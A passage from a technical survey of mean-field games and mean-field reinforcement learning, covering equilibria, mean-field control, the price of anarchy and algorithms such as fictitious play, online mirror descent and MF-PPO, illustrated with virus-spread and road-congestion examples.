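If 20% of the computers are infected and owners repair with probability ¼, tomorrow's figure is 15% + 8% = 23%. It keeps climbing towards 50% and stays there, because at that level an eighth of all computers recover each day and another eighth fall ill. (A richer version with four states, in which computers are also either defended or undefended, runs through the monograph by Carmona and Laurière (2026), *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*.)

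### Stationary equilibrium

A stationary equilibrium is a pair $(\mu^*,\pi^*)$ that meets two conditions:

$$\mu^*=\Gamma_P(\mu^*,\pi^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V(\mu^*,\pi^*)=\max_{\pi}V(\mu^*,\pi)$$

Here $V(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of an agent that follows $\pi$ while the population stays at $\mu$. The equation on the left requires the policy to reproduce the distribution, and the one on the right requires the policy to be a best response to it. The same $\mu^*$ appears on both sides of the best-response condition because one agent out of infinitely many cannot shift the distribution by changing its policy. Once $\mu$ is fixed, finding the best response is an ordinary single-agent problem in a stationary environment. The remaining difficulty is that the policy and the distribution are each needed to find the other.

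Suppose each computer owner pays 1 for every day of infection and about 2.77 for a repair, with a discount factor of 0.9. When half the computers are infected, a repaired one has a ¼ chance per day of catching the virus again. The owner of an infected computer then expects a total discounted cost of 10 with or without the repair. Owners are therefore willing to repair a quarter of the time, which is the rate that keeps the infected share at one half, so both conditions hold.

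The equilibrium conditions also hold in two other cases. If no computer is infected, none becomes infected. If all are infected, a repaired computer has a ½ chance per day of catching the virus again, so repairs are not worthwhile, nobody makes them, and the whole network stays infected. The same game thus has three equilibria, ranging from no infection to complete infection. Yardim and colleagues note that an equilibrium always exists if rewards and transitions change at most in proportion to changes in the distribution, but this condition does not guarantee that it is unique.

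Rush hours and epidemics change over time, so a stationary distribution cannot describe them. The finite-horizon version of the game has a separate policy and population distribution for each time step. A sequence of policies is an equilibrium if its exploitability, the most one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, is zero.

In MF-Q, finitely many agents each use an average of their own neighbours' actions, which differs from agent to agent and fluctuates randomly. The population distribution, by contrast, is usually over states rather than actions and is the same for everyone. Without shared shocks, anyone who knows the model can calculate the distribution's path in advance, and an agent that has done so needs to observe only its own state. However, the distribution leaves out local detail, as did the physicists' estimate of the Curie point.

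### When one planner chooses for everyone

In mean-field control, the infinite population cooperates. All agents follow one policy, and a planner chooses it to maximise their average reward. If $\mu^\pi$ is the distribution that policy $\pi$ produces, the two problems are

$$\text{game: find }\pi\text{ with }\;V(\mu^{\pi},\pi)\ge V(\mu^{\pi},\pi')\;\text{ for all }\pi'\qquad\qquad\text{control: }\;\max_{\pi}V(\mu^{\pi},\pi)$$

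In a mean-field game, an agent considering $\pi'$ compares it with $\pi$ while the population distribution stays fixed at the one $\pi$ produced, whereas in mean-field control, changing the policy also changes the distribution.

A computer owner weighs the cost of a repair against the benefit to their own computer, while the planner also counts the infections that the repair prevents elsewhere. Suppose half the network is infected and the planner has every infected computer repaired every day. The infected share falls to 12.5%, then 5.5%, then 2.6%. The total discounted cost per computer is about 2.6, compared with 8.5 if the population stays in the equilibrium where half the computers are infected. The best possible plan may cost even less.

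Agents can cooperate without constant communication. In *Social Certainty Equivalence in Mean Field LQG Control*, Huang, Caines and Malhamé studied agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs who minimise the sum of everyone's costs. Each agent used only its own state and a function computed beforehand, and the average cost per agent approached a central planner's optimum as the population grew.

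In mixed cases, known as mean-field type games, several planners each control a population and compete with one another, as rival delivery firms might.

### Why the planner's state is a whole distribution

An individual's state does not tell the planner enough. Whether it is worth repairing an infected computer depends on how many others are infected. Carmona and Laurière therefore "lift" the problem to a new decision process with the following parts:

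- The state is the population distribution $\mu$.
- The action $\bar a$ is a joint distribution of states and actions, in which the states must be distributed as in $\mu$. In other words, the planner decides for each state what share of the agents there takes each action.
- The next state is the distribution that results when the agents carry this out.
- The cost $\hat f(\mu,\bar a)$ is the average cost over the population. (Carmona and Laurière minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which comes to the same thing.)

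The lifted process has a single decision maker, so the standard single-agent theory applies again. The lowest achievable cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\mu)=\min_{\bar a}\left\{\hat f(\mu,\bar a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[J\big(\hat F(\mu,\bar a,\varepsilon^0)\big)\right]\right\}$$

where $\hat F$ gives the next distribution and $\varepsilon^0$ is a random shock that the whole population shares. Start with any guess for $J$, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat. Under continuity conditions this step is a contraction, so the guesses converge to the one correct answer. If the sets of states and actions are also compact, which finite sets always are, there is an optimal policy that does not change over time and never requires the planner to toss a coin. The plan itself may still divide the agents in one state among several actions.

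The lifted process remains tractable as the number of agents grows, but not as the number of individual states grows. Rounding the fraction of agents in each state to the nearest hundredth gives 176,851 possible distributions with four states and about 4.3 trillion with ten. Tables soon become too large to use, so neural networks replace them.

### Shocks that hit everyone

Random shocks to individual agents average out in an infinite population, but common noise does not, because it affects all agents at once. Examples are a storm for drivers or a market crash for traders. In the network, suppose the strength of the virus varies from day to day, so that a healthy computer's chance of infection is either $0.2\mu$ or $0.8\mu$ with equal probability. If 20% are infected today and owners repair with probability ¼, tomorrow's share is about 18% on a mild day and 28% on a bad one. The average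 is still 23%, but the actual share doesn't get closer to it as the population grows.

Without common noise, the distribution follows a single path, so the planner can work out the whole schedule in advance. Common noise makes the distribution random, so the planner has to watch it and react. Agents in a game must do the same and can no longer act on their own state alone. Carmona and Laurière add that the planner's own experiments work like common noise, because the randomness does not average out when the planner picks a plan at random and gives it to everyone. This randomness is useful when the planner still has to learn which plans work.

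Common noise also makes the mathematics harder. *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls* (2019) deals with the conditions under which the lifted process remains equivalent to the original problem when states are continuous. *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* (2026) extends the lifting to agents that are not interchangeable. Each agent has a label, and the planner's state becomes a joint distribution of labels and individual states.

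### Two roads and the price of anarchy

The gap between competition and cooperation is easiest to see in a game with no changing state. Many drivers choose between two roads. Road A always takes 1 unit of time, and Road B takes $x$ units, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers using it.

As long as anyone uses A, road B costs less than 1 and drivers on A gain by switching. In equilibrium everyone therefore takes B, and everyone pays 1. A planner would minimise the average cost

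$$x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1=x^2-x+1$$

which is lowest at $x=½$. Half the drivers then pay 1 and the other half pay ½, so the average is ¾. Nobody is worse off than in the equilibrium, though only half the drivers gain. The equilibrium misses this because an extra driver on B pays $x$ but also slows down all the others there, adding another $x$ to their combined cost. Drivers ignore that second part.

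The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the planner's cost, here $1/¾=4/3$. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) gives 4/3 as the upper bound for linear congestion games on any network, where drivers are infinitely small and each road's cost rises linearly with traffic. The ratio can be higher when costs are not linear. If road B costs $x^{10}$, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full, the ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent increases.

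Adding the same constant to all costs changes the ratio without changing anyone's behaviour. For example, adding a fixed charge of 1 to both roads leaves the drivers' choices and the amount they waste unchanged, but lowers the ratio from 1.33 to 2/1.75, or about 1.14. To correct this, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) proposes measuring costs from a meaningful reference point, such as the cost of not travelling.

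The planner's solution is also unstable, because any driver on A could save ½ by moving to B. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, a 2023 paper on mean-field models, introduces a "price of instability" for social optima and studies populations in which only some agents cooperate.

### How large the gap is in mean-field games

In general there is a gap. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, studied agents that steer through a continuous space, pushed about by random noise, and pay for their movements and for the crowd. Let $F(y,m)$ be the crowd cost at position $y$ when the population distribution is $m$. If the game has no cost at the final time, it has an equilibrium as good as the planner's plan from every starting distribution if and only if

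$$\int\frac{\delta F}{\delta m}(y,m,x)\,m(dy)=0\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }m$$

The derivative inside the integral is the change in cost at $y$ when a little more of the population moves to $x$, measured relative to the average over all positions. The condition therefore means that an agent's total effect on everybody else is the same wherever it goes. The two-road example does not satisfy the condition, because a driver on B slows others down and a driver on A does not. Cardaliaguet and Rainer note that games of the required form are rare in practice.

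They also bounded the gap from below and above, using the size of this spillover along the equilibrium path. The upper bound requires extra assumptions, including convexity. They compare costs by subtraction because a ratio makes little sense in their setting. Their bounds depend on the details of each game, so they include no universal constant like 4/3.

Exact ratios are available for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, found that selfish agents and the planner's agents scatter around their average to exactly the same degree. The two populations differ only in how the average moves, and the equilibrium's extra cost is

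$$\tfrac12\,B\int_0^T\left(\Delta\bar\eta_t\;\bar x_t\right)^2dt$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the population's average state in equilibrium, $\Delta\bar\eta_t$ measures how differently the selfish agents and the planner respond to that average, and $B$ is a constant. If the average starts at zero it stays there, and the ratio is 1.

Suppose, for example, that part of each agent's cost is its squared distance from $s$ times the average state, and that agents affect one another only through this term. If $s=1$, everyone wants to be near the average, and the equilibrium is efficient because an agent that shifts the average slightly helps those on one side as much as it hurts those on the other. If $s=½$, everyone wants to be at half the average, these effects no longer cancel, and the ratio exceeds 1 unless the average is zero. Carmona and colleagues also showed that the ratio tends to 1 as the cost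 of effort grows without bound, since neither the agents nor the planner can then do much. When effort becomes extremely effective, the ratio stays above 1 except for one particular balance of costs.

*On the Effect of Time Preferences on the Price of Anarchy* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) studies a game in which agents repeatedly choose among jobs, each with a reward and a completion time that grows with congestion. The price of anarchy is the planner's long-run reward rate divided by that of the worst equilibrium. It is at most 2 if agents do not discount future rewards, but has no upper limit if they discount exponentially, as the factor $\gamma$ does in most reinforcement learning.

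The ratio is infinite because the agents are impatient while Li and colleagues measure welfare without discounting, not because of congestion. Suppose one job pays 1 after one unit of time and another pays 10,000 after ten units, and each unit of waiting shrinks a reward's value by a factor of $e\approx2.72$. Repeating the quick job for ever is then worth 0.58 to an agent, and repeating the slow one is worth 0.45. Everyone therefore takes the quick job and earns 1 per unit of time, although the slow one would earn 1,000. The agents do not get in each other's way here, and an agent on its own would make the same choice. The figure of 2 is the better guide to how much competition reduces welfare in this game. It also holds under power-law discounting, in which agents become more patient about the distant future, provided that a stationary equilibrium exists.

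Discounting can also change the number of equilibria. In an example with two jobs that draw on one shared resource, Li and colleagues found a single, stable equilibrium without discounting. With exponential discounting, they found three: the original, a second stable one, and an unstable one between them. Which equilibrium such a population reaches depends on its starting state.

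## Which algorithms find an equilibrium of a large population?

A designer with a model or simulator of an infinite population can compute an equilibrium before any agent acts, either to predict what the population will do or to give each agent its policy. Unlike agents that all learn at once in a real system, the designer can test any policy against any distribution. An obvious method, based on the two equilibrium conditions, is to find the best response to the current distribution, compute the distribution that this policy produces, and repeat.

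### Best-response iteration

In symbols, round $k+1$ of the loop is

$$\pi^{k+1}\in\mathrm{BR}(\mu^k),\qquad \mu^{k+1}=\mu^{\pi^{k+1}}$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\mu)$ is the set of best responses to $\mu$, and $\mu^\pi$ is the distribution that arises when everyone follows $\pi$. (In a finite-horizon game it is a whole sequence of distributions.) If the loop ever stops moving, it has found an equilibrium.

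The best-response loop often never stops. For example, consider two roads where the travel time on each equals the fraction of drivers using it. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each road. If the loop starts with 60% on the first road, the second is faster, so the best response sends everyone there. The second road then has a travel time of 1 and the first has 0, so everyone switches back, and the drivers keep alternating between the roads forever. Exploitability starts at 0.12, because the average travel time is 0.52 and a driver who switched to the second road would take 0.4. After one round it rises to 1 and stays there.

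Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, found the same behaviour in a simulated concert room, a 15 × 15 grid in which agents want to reach two spots near the bottom wall but dislike crowds. The loop oscillated at high exploitability for 1,000 rounds. They computed all transitions exactly, so sampling noise cannot explain the oscillation.

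The loop is certain to converge if it is a contraction. Write $\Gamma(\mu)$ for the distribution that one round produces from $\mu$. The condition is that some constant $\kappa<1$ satisfies

$$\lVert\Gamma(\mu)-\Gamma(\nu)\rVert_1\le\kappa\,\lVert\mu-\nu\rVert_1\quad\text{for all }\mu,\nu$$

The road game is far from satisfying this. Starting points with 49% and 51% of drivers on the first road are almost identical, but after one round all the drivers are on the first road in the 49% case and on the second in the 51% case.

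With finitely many states and actions, the condition hardly ever holds in an interesting game. Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bench-MFG* that if the best response is always unique and varies continuously with the distribution, it must be the same policy for every distribution. A unique best response never randomises, because an agent that randomises between two actions must be indifferent between them. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and a continuous function cannot jump between them. If the first road had a toll worth more than 1, for example, everyone would take the second road whatever the others did. The loop would finish in one round, but only because traffic no longer influenced anyone's choice.

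### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of what the others have done so far. The mean-field version averages the distributions:

$$\pi^k\in\mathrm{BR}(\bar\mu^{k-1}),\qquad \bar\mu^k=\bar\mu^{k-1}+\frac{\mu^{\pi^k}-\bar\mu^{k-1}}{k+1}$$

In the example with two roads, the average share of the population on the first road starts at 0.6. The best response puts nobody on that road, so the average falls to 0.3. The next best response puts everybody there, and the average rises to 0.53. The average then goes to 0.4, 0.52 and 0.43, approaching one half.

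The average converges slowly because each new distribution gets less weight than the one before. After $n$ terms it can still be $0.4/n$ away from one half, so getting within 0.001 can take about 400 rounds. Giving each new distribution a fixed weight, known as damping, speeds up the early rounds but does not converge in this game. With a weight of 0.1, the fraction on the first road ends up alternating between about 0.47 and 0.53.

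Only the average converges, while the best responses go on flipping between the roads. The designer therefore has to extract a policy from the average. One way is to imagine a population in which an equal share of agents follows each past policy. A single policy that does the same job weights each past policy, in each state, by how many agents it brought there:

$$\bar\pi^k(a|x)=\frac{\sum_i \mu^{\pi^i}(x)\,\pi^i(a|x)}{\sum_i \mu^{\pi^i}(x)}$$

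Guo and Laurière warn that this policy may not reproduce the average distribution exactly. It does when the transitions do not depend on the population.

Proofs of convergence usually assume Lasry–Lions monotonicity, which means roughly that rewards fall where crowds grow. Suppose the reward splits into a part $\psi(x,a)$ that ignores the population and a part $g(x,\mu)$ that does not depend on the action. The condition is then

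$$\sum_x\big(g(x,\mu)-g(x,\nu)\big)\big(\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big)\le 0\quad\text{for all }\mu,\nu$$

In the road game, if $m$ and $m'$ are the fractions of agents on the first road, the sum is $-2(m-m')^2$, so the game satisfies the condition. If the sum is strictly negative whenever the two distributions differ, there is only one equilibrium. In the version of the 3 × 3 grid game with infinitely many agents, where agents want to match the majority, the sum is $+8(m-m')^2$, so the condition fails.

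The guarantee applies only to a continuous-time version of fictitious play, whose exploitability shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and only when transitions do not depend on the population. It therefore does not cover the computer-virus game, where having more infected machines raises the chance of infection.

Fictitious play can also converge without monotonicity. In the matching game, if it starts with 60% choosing up, it moves steadily towards everyone choosing up, which is an equilibrium. That game has a potential, a single function of the distribution whose slopes are the rewards, so agents who move towards higher rewards also increase the potential. The road game also has a potential, $-\tfrac12\left(m^2+(1-m)^2\right)$, which is largest at $m=\tfrac12$. Guo and Laurière point out that in potential games fictitious play is the same as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation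 method. *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) studies fictitious play in potential games without assuming monotonicity.

### Online mirror descent

Fictitious play has to solve a full single-agent problem in every round. Online mirror descent only has to evaluate the current policy, which is cheaper, and it remembers past Q-functions instead of past distributions. Each round has three steps:

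$$Q^k=Q^{\pi^k,\mu^{\pi^k}},\qquad \bar q^{\,k+1}=\bar q^{\,k}+\eta\,Q^k,\qquad \pi^{k+1}(\cdot|x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\bar q^{\,k+1}(x,\cdot)\big)$$

The algorithm computes the Q-function of the current policy against the population distribution that the policy produces, adds this Q-function, scaled by a step size $\eta$, to a running total, and turns the total into a new policy. An action must do badly for many rounds before its probability becomes small, so one crowded day on a road does not send everybody to the other road.

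With $\eta=1$ and 60% of drivers initially on the first road, the fraction on that road goes 0.6, 0.55, 0.53, 0.51. Its distance from one half roughly halves every round and is about 0.0001 after ten rounds. The policy itself converges here, so it doesn't need to be averaged over rounds.

The speed depends on the step size. In the road game, a nearly even split of traffic settles only if $\eta$ is below 4. With $\eta=10$, the share of traffic on the first road ends up swinging between about 1% and 99%. Multiplying the congestion penalty by ten divides the largest workable step size by ten.

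In *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021) proved that the continuous-time version converges under monotonicity assumptions, including in games with several populations or common noise. They also solved games with hundreds of billions of states and found the method much faster than fictitious play. The proof does not cover the discrete rounds that a computer runs, where, as the road example shows, a large step can prevent convergence even in a monotone game.

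### Entropy regularisation and its bias

Another remedy, entropy regularisation, changes the game instead of the algorithm. It gives agents a bonus for acting randomly, equal to a temperature $\tau$ times the entropy of their policy, $-\sum_a\pi(a|x)\ln\pi(a|x)$. The best response is then a softmax of the Q-values divided by $\tau$. It is unique and changes smoothly with the distribution, which removes the obstacle that Magnino and colleagues identified.

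On the two roads, the plain loop becomes

$$m_{\text{next}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{(2m-1)/\tau}}$$

This curve is steepest at one half, where its slope is $-1/(2\tau)$, so the loop is a contraction if $\tau$ is above ½. In that case it converges to one half, which is the right answer only because the roads are identical.

The bias shows up when the first road has a toll of 0.2. The true equilibrium then puts 40% of drivers on that road, and both roads cost 0.6. With $\tau=0.6$, the regularised loop converges to about 45.5%, and a driver could still save 0.05 by deviating. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 gives 41.7% and an exploitability of 0.014, but the plain loop oscillates again. The convergence proof for MF-Q involves the same conflict between reducing the bias and ensuring convergence.

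Damping eases the conflict in the road game. Guo and Laurière show that a softmax loop in a congestion game of this kind converges if the weight on each new distribution is below $2/(1+1/(2\tau))$, which is one third when $\tau=0.1$. In a game where agents want to follow the crowd, damping cannot stabilise the even split once the temperature is low enough. This does no harm on the 3 × 3 grid, where the even split was the worst of the three outcomes.

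Regularisation also makes strong guarantees possible. In the results that Yardim and colleagues compiled for stationary games, the number of rounds regularised methods need grows only logarithmically with the required precision. But that precision is measured against the regularised equilibrium, so running the algorithm longer does not remove the bias from regularisation. Without contraction, monotonicity or similar structure, computing an equilibrium can be intractable. *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) combines regularisation with fictitious play for games in which agents decide when to quit, and proves convergence to the regularised equilibrium under Lasry–Lions monotonicity.

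### Deep versions

Fictitious play averages policies, and online mirror descent adds up Q-functions. This is simple arithmetic when the policies and Q-functions are stored in tables, but averaging the weights of two neural networks does not give a network that computes the average of their outputs. Keeping every past network works, but the memory needed grows with each round.

Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, offered a solution for each algorithm. For fictitious play, they train a second network to imitate the average policy. In each round, a deep Q-network learns a best response, and the algorithm saves a sample of the states this response visits and the actions it takes. The second network learns from all the saved samples to predict the action from the state. The algorithm can then discard old Q-networks,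 though the store of samples keeps growing during training.

Online mirror descent can avoid storing anything, thanks to an identity called the Munchausen trick. Let $\tau=1/\eta$. Because the current policy is a softmax of the running total, its logarithm already contains that total:

$$\tau\ln\pi^k(a|x)=\sum_{i<k}Q^i(x,a)-c(x)$$

The number $c(x)$ is the same for all actions, so it has no effect on a softmax. Adding $\tau\ln\pi^k$ to the newest Q-function therefore does the same job as adding all the old ones:

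$$\pi^{k+1}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tilde Q^k/\tau\big),\qquad \tilde Q^k=Q^k+\tau\ln\pi^k$$

One network can learn $\tilde Q^k$ directly from sampled transitions, because it satisfies

$$\tilde Q^k(x,a)=r(x,a,\mu^k)+\tau\ln\pi^k(a|x)+\mathbb E\left[\tilde Q^k(x',a')-\tau\ln\pi^k(a'|x')\right]$$

The first logarithm adds the memory for the current state, and the second removes the memory for the next state, which would otherwise enter the current value as if it were reward.

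The same update can also be read as choosing the new policy to maximise its value minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. This penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, so the Munchausen form does not bias the equilibrium, unlike entropy regularisation, whose penalty on certainty remains at the solution.

In practice some bias returns. The probability of a bad action approaches zero, so its logarithm approaches minus infinity, which causes numerical problems. Laurière and colleagues therefore multiply the first logarithm by a number $\alpha$ below 1. They show that this is equivalent to solving a game with an entropy bonus of temperature $(1-\alpha)\tau$, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes the algorithm more stable but less accurate.

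They tested both methods on an epidemic, a game where agents try to stay near the population's average position, an exploration task, a maze with congestion, and a chase between three populations. The Munchausen method reduced exploitability faster than the average-policy network in all five, and it beat deep versions of the plain loop, policy iteration and a regularised loop. The epidemic is informative because its infection rates depend on the population, so the monotonicity guarantee does not apply.

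### Population-aware policies

All these methods compute an equilibrium for one starting distribution, and the resulting policy uses only the agent's own state and the time, so it may fail if the starting distribution changes. Suppose agents want to spread out evenly in a room. An agent in the middle should move away from the side where the crowd started, but its own position and the time do not determine which side that was.

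A population-aware policy, also called a master policy, takes the current distribution as an extra input, $\pi_n(a|x,\mu_n)$. It solves the problem if it is an equilibrium from every starting distribution. Wu, Laurière and colleagues (2024), in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such policies with the Munchausen trick. Their network takes the time, the agent's state and a histogram of the population as inputs. In each round, the algorithm simulates the population from several starting distributions and mixes the transitions in one replay buffer, because a network trained on one starting distribution after another forgets the earlier ones. The algorithm can empty the buffer before the next round because the logarithm of the policy retains the information from earlier rounds.

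They compared five deep methods on four standard games. Two were exploration tasks, in one room and in four connected rooms, where agents are rewarded for avoiding crowds. In the beach bar game, agents want to be near a bar but not in a crowd. In the linear-quadratic game they want to be near the population's average position. "Blind" methods do not see the distribution. The table gives exploitability after 200 training rounds, on starting distributions that the networks had not trained on:

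| Method | One room | Four rooms | Beach bar | Linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, blind | 135.32 | 146.45 | 83.24 | 0 |
| 2022 Munchausen method, blind | 175.91 | 166.84 | 80.81 | 0 |
| New method, blind | 163.42 | 159.67 | 61.71 | 0 |
| Fictitious play, aware | 84.76 | 72.66 | 40.12 | 22.78 |
| New method, aware | 78.2 | 60.0 | 22.05 | 8.20 |

In the first three games, whether a policy observes the population distribution matters more than the choice of algorithm. Both distribution-aware methods beat every blind one, while the new method beats aware fictitious play by 8% in the one-room game, 17% in the four-room game and 45% in the beach bar game. The result is reversed in the linear-quadratic game. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving is so small there that agents can all go to one fixed meeting point wherever they start, so a blind policy is enough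 and the extra input only makes learning harder.

The aware policies are still far from equilibrium on new starting distributions. Exploitability was lower on the training distributions, and Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting and too little training data, since they trained on only five distributions. When they trained on 30, a network with two layers of 64 units failed to converge, but one with layers of 256 units converged, and the new method again beat aware fictitious play. In another test, extra agents joined a population of 500 partway through an exploration task. The population still spread out evenly when 200 agents joined, but not when 2,500 did.

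*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) extends the approach to games with common noise, where agents have to observe the population distribution even if they know the initial distribution.

### Fictitious play against mirror descent in newer benchmarks

The early papers favoured online mirror descent, but the 2026 results are more divided. In the concert room with mild congestion and no random movement, Guo and Laurière found that mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 had the lowest exploitability after 1,000 rounds, about 0.008. When they increased the congestion penalty tenfold, the same step size left exploitability high. A step size of 0.01 reduced it to 0.66, slightly worse than the 0.53 reached by fictitious play with softmax responses. The road example also needed smaller steps when congestion was stronger. With random movement added,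 ordinary fictitious play did best, with an exploitability of 0.17, compared with 0.48 for mirror descent with a step size of 0.01.

Magnino and colleagues tested eight algorithms on stationary games, using exact computation instead of neural networks. Some games were hand-made, and others were randomly generated, with the population affecting both rewards and transitions. Mirror descent often did well on the hand-made games, particularly a rock-paper-scissors game that has no potential, but it was very sensitive to tuning. On random games with 25 states and 10 actions, mirror descent's average exploitability was about 1.4 to 1.5, compared with 0.003 or less for fictitious play, which has no step size to tune. Fictitious play also converged in games without monotone rewards, where no theorem guarantees convergence.

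The plain best-response loop did just as well on those 25-state games, with an average exploitability below 0.001. A spread-out population probably averages away most of the random influences, so the best response rarely changes. In one set of ten random games with five states and five actions, the loop's average exploitability was 1.65, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so it failed badly on some of them. Magnino and colleagues recommend always trying the plain loop first to see whether a game needs a more elaborate method.

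When a game has several equilibria, low exploitability does not show which one an algorithm has found. In one game with two beach bars, agents like crowds, so the whole population can gather at either bar. Mirror descent found one equilibrium, and a search method that directly minimises exploitability found the other. Guo and Laurière describe a way to search for several equilibria. They combine the equilibrium conditions into one non-negative function that is zero only at an equilibrium, and reduce it by gradient descent. If the rewards and transitions are smooth and well behaved, the method converges from any start close enough to an equilibrium, and it does not require contraction or monotonicity. Different starts can lead to different equilibria, which the designer can then compare.

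## How can a neural network learn from a whole population without tracking every agent?

The population-aware policies of the last section received the population as a histogram. A network can also take in a population in other ways, and each has its own cost:

| Input | What the network receives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | The share of agents in each state | The input grows with the number of states |
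| Permutation-invariant network | Every agent's state, in any order | The network has to process every agent |
| Random sample | The states of $k$ agents | Sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ |
| Learned summary | A few numbers averaged over the agents | Data, to learn which numbers matter |

### Histograms and tables of distributions

A neural network may not be necessary if agents have few possible states. Carmona and Laurière use tabular Q-learning to solve the planner's lifted decision process, whose state is the population's distribution across those states. Because there are infinitely many distributions, they use a finite grid of them, such as all those in which the share of agents in each state is a whole percentage. The planner's action is a rule for what the agents in each state do.

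In each update, the planner applies a rule $a$ to a grid distribution $\mu$. The population moves to a new distribution, which the algorithm rounds to the nearest grid point $\mu'$. Then

$$Q(\mu,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(\mu,a)+\eta\left[f(\mu,a)+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(\mu',a')\right]$$

where $f$ is the average cost over the population and $\eta$ is the step size. The rounding limits the accuracy. Suppose that costs and transitions change at most in proportion to the distribution and the rule, that the lowest achievable cost does too, and that the algorithm keeps returning to every entry. Then, with high probability, the final error is at most

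$$\varepsilon+C\,(\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_A)$$

The term $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more updates. The other two measure how coarse the grids of distributions and rules are, and only finer grids reduce them.

Finer grids quickly make the table too large to compute. With four states and two actions, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 176,851 distributions, and the table needs one entry for each pair of distribution and rule. If all agents in the same state must take the same action, there are $2^4=16$ rules and 2.8 million entries. If the planner can also split the agents in each state between the two actions in steps of 0.01, the table has 18 trillion entries. With ten states, the table has about 4.4 quadrillion entries even without splitting, and one pass over it takes that many updates. Halving the spacing of both grids enlarges the table with splitting by a factor of about 128 for four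 states and about 524,000 for ten.

A neural network that takes the histogram as input avoids the table and can generalise between similar distributions, but it still needs one input per state. A map of 100 × 100 cells needs 10,000 inputs, and with 500 agents at least 95% of them are zero. The network also has no information about which cells are next to each other unless the designer builds it in.

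### Networks that ignore the order of the agents

A designer could instead feed in a list of all the agents' states. An ordinary network treats the first place in the list differently from the second, so it has to learn from experience that swapping two identical agents changes nothing. A permutation-invariant network gives the same output for every order by construction. The standard design, called Deep Sets, is

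$$F(s,s_1,\dots,s_N,a)=h\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi(s,s_i,a)\right)$$

The network $\phi$ turns each agent's state into a list of numbers, and the network $h$ turns the average of these lists into the output. If $\phi$ marks the agent's state with a 1 in a list of zeros, the average is the histogram of states. But $\phi$ can learn a shorter list. Suppose agents stand along a line. Their average position is 0 whether they all stand at 0 or half stand at −1 and half at 1. If $\phi$ outputs each position and its square, the averages are (0, 0) in the first case and (0, 1) in the second.

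The number of weights does not depend on $N$, but $\phi$ must run once per agent. Like the mean action, the average does not include the number of agents, so the network lacks that information unless it receives it separately.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a cooperative task with homogeneous agents always has an optimal policy that ignores the order in which they are listed. A designer can therefore search only among such policies and still find an optimal one. This search is much smaller, just as there are far fewer possible action counts than joint actions.

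### MF-PPO

Li and colleagues built their algorithm, MF-PPO, on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. All agents share a policy $\pi(a|s,d)$ that depends on the agent's own state $s$ and the population distribution $d$. The aim is to maximise the discounted team reward

$$V^\pi(s,d)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,d_t,a_t)\right]$$

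The actor $F^A$ and the critic $F^Q$ are both permutation-invariant networks, and they see $d$ through the states of $N$ agents. The policy is a softmax of $F^A/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. Each round $k$ goes as follows:

1. The critic learns the Q-function of the current policy $\pi_k$ from sampled transitions.
2. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_a\pi(a|s,d)\,F^Q_k(s,d,a)-\upsilon_k\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s,d)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot|s,d)\big)\right]$$

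3. The exact solution is a softmax of $F^Q_k/\upsilon_k+F^A_k/\tau_k$, and the actor learns to reproduce this sum.

The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and $\upsilon_k$ sets how strongly the update penalizes that change. Because of the sum in step 3, this is a form of online mirror descent, applied to a common reward instead of an equilibrium. With the temperatures that Li and colleagues chose, the actor only has to store the running average of all the critics so far, and the policy becomes more deterministic as the temperature falls.

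After $K$ rounds, the best policy found is within a constant times $1/\sqrt K$ of the optimum for an infinite population. More agents make the critic more accurate, because their states serve as samples of the distribution.

However, the proof requires the number of agents to grow like $K^3$ and the width of the actor network like $K^6$, so a gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds, a million times as many agents and a network $10^{12}$ times as wide. It also covers only networks without the outer function $h$ and assumes that the true Q-function of every policy has the same form, an average of separate terms for each of the other agents. This assumption is close to the pairwise one behind MF-Q, and a reward like the one in Gaussian squeeze violates it. Li and colleagues remark that the analysis extends to deeper networks, but they prove it only for networks without $h$.

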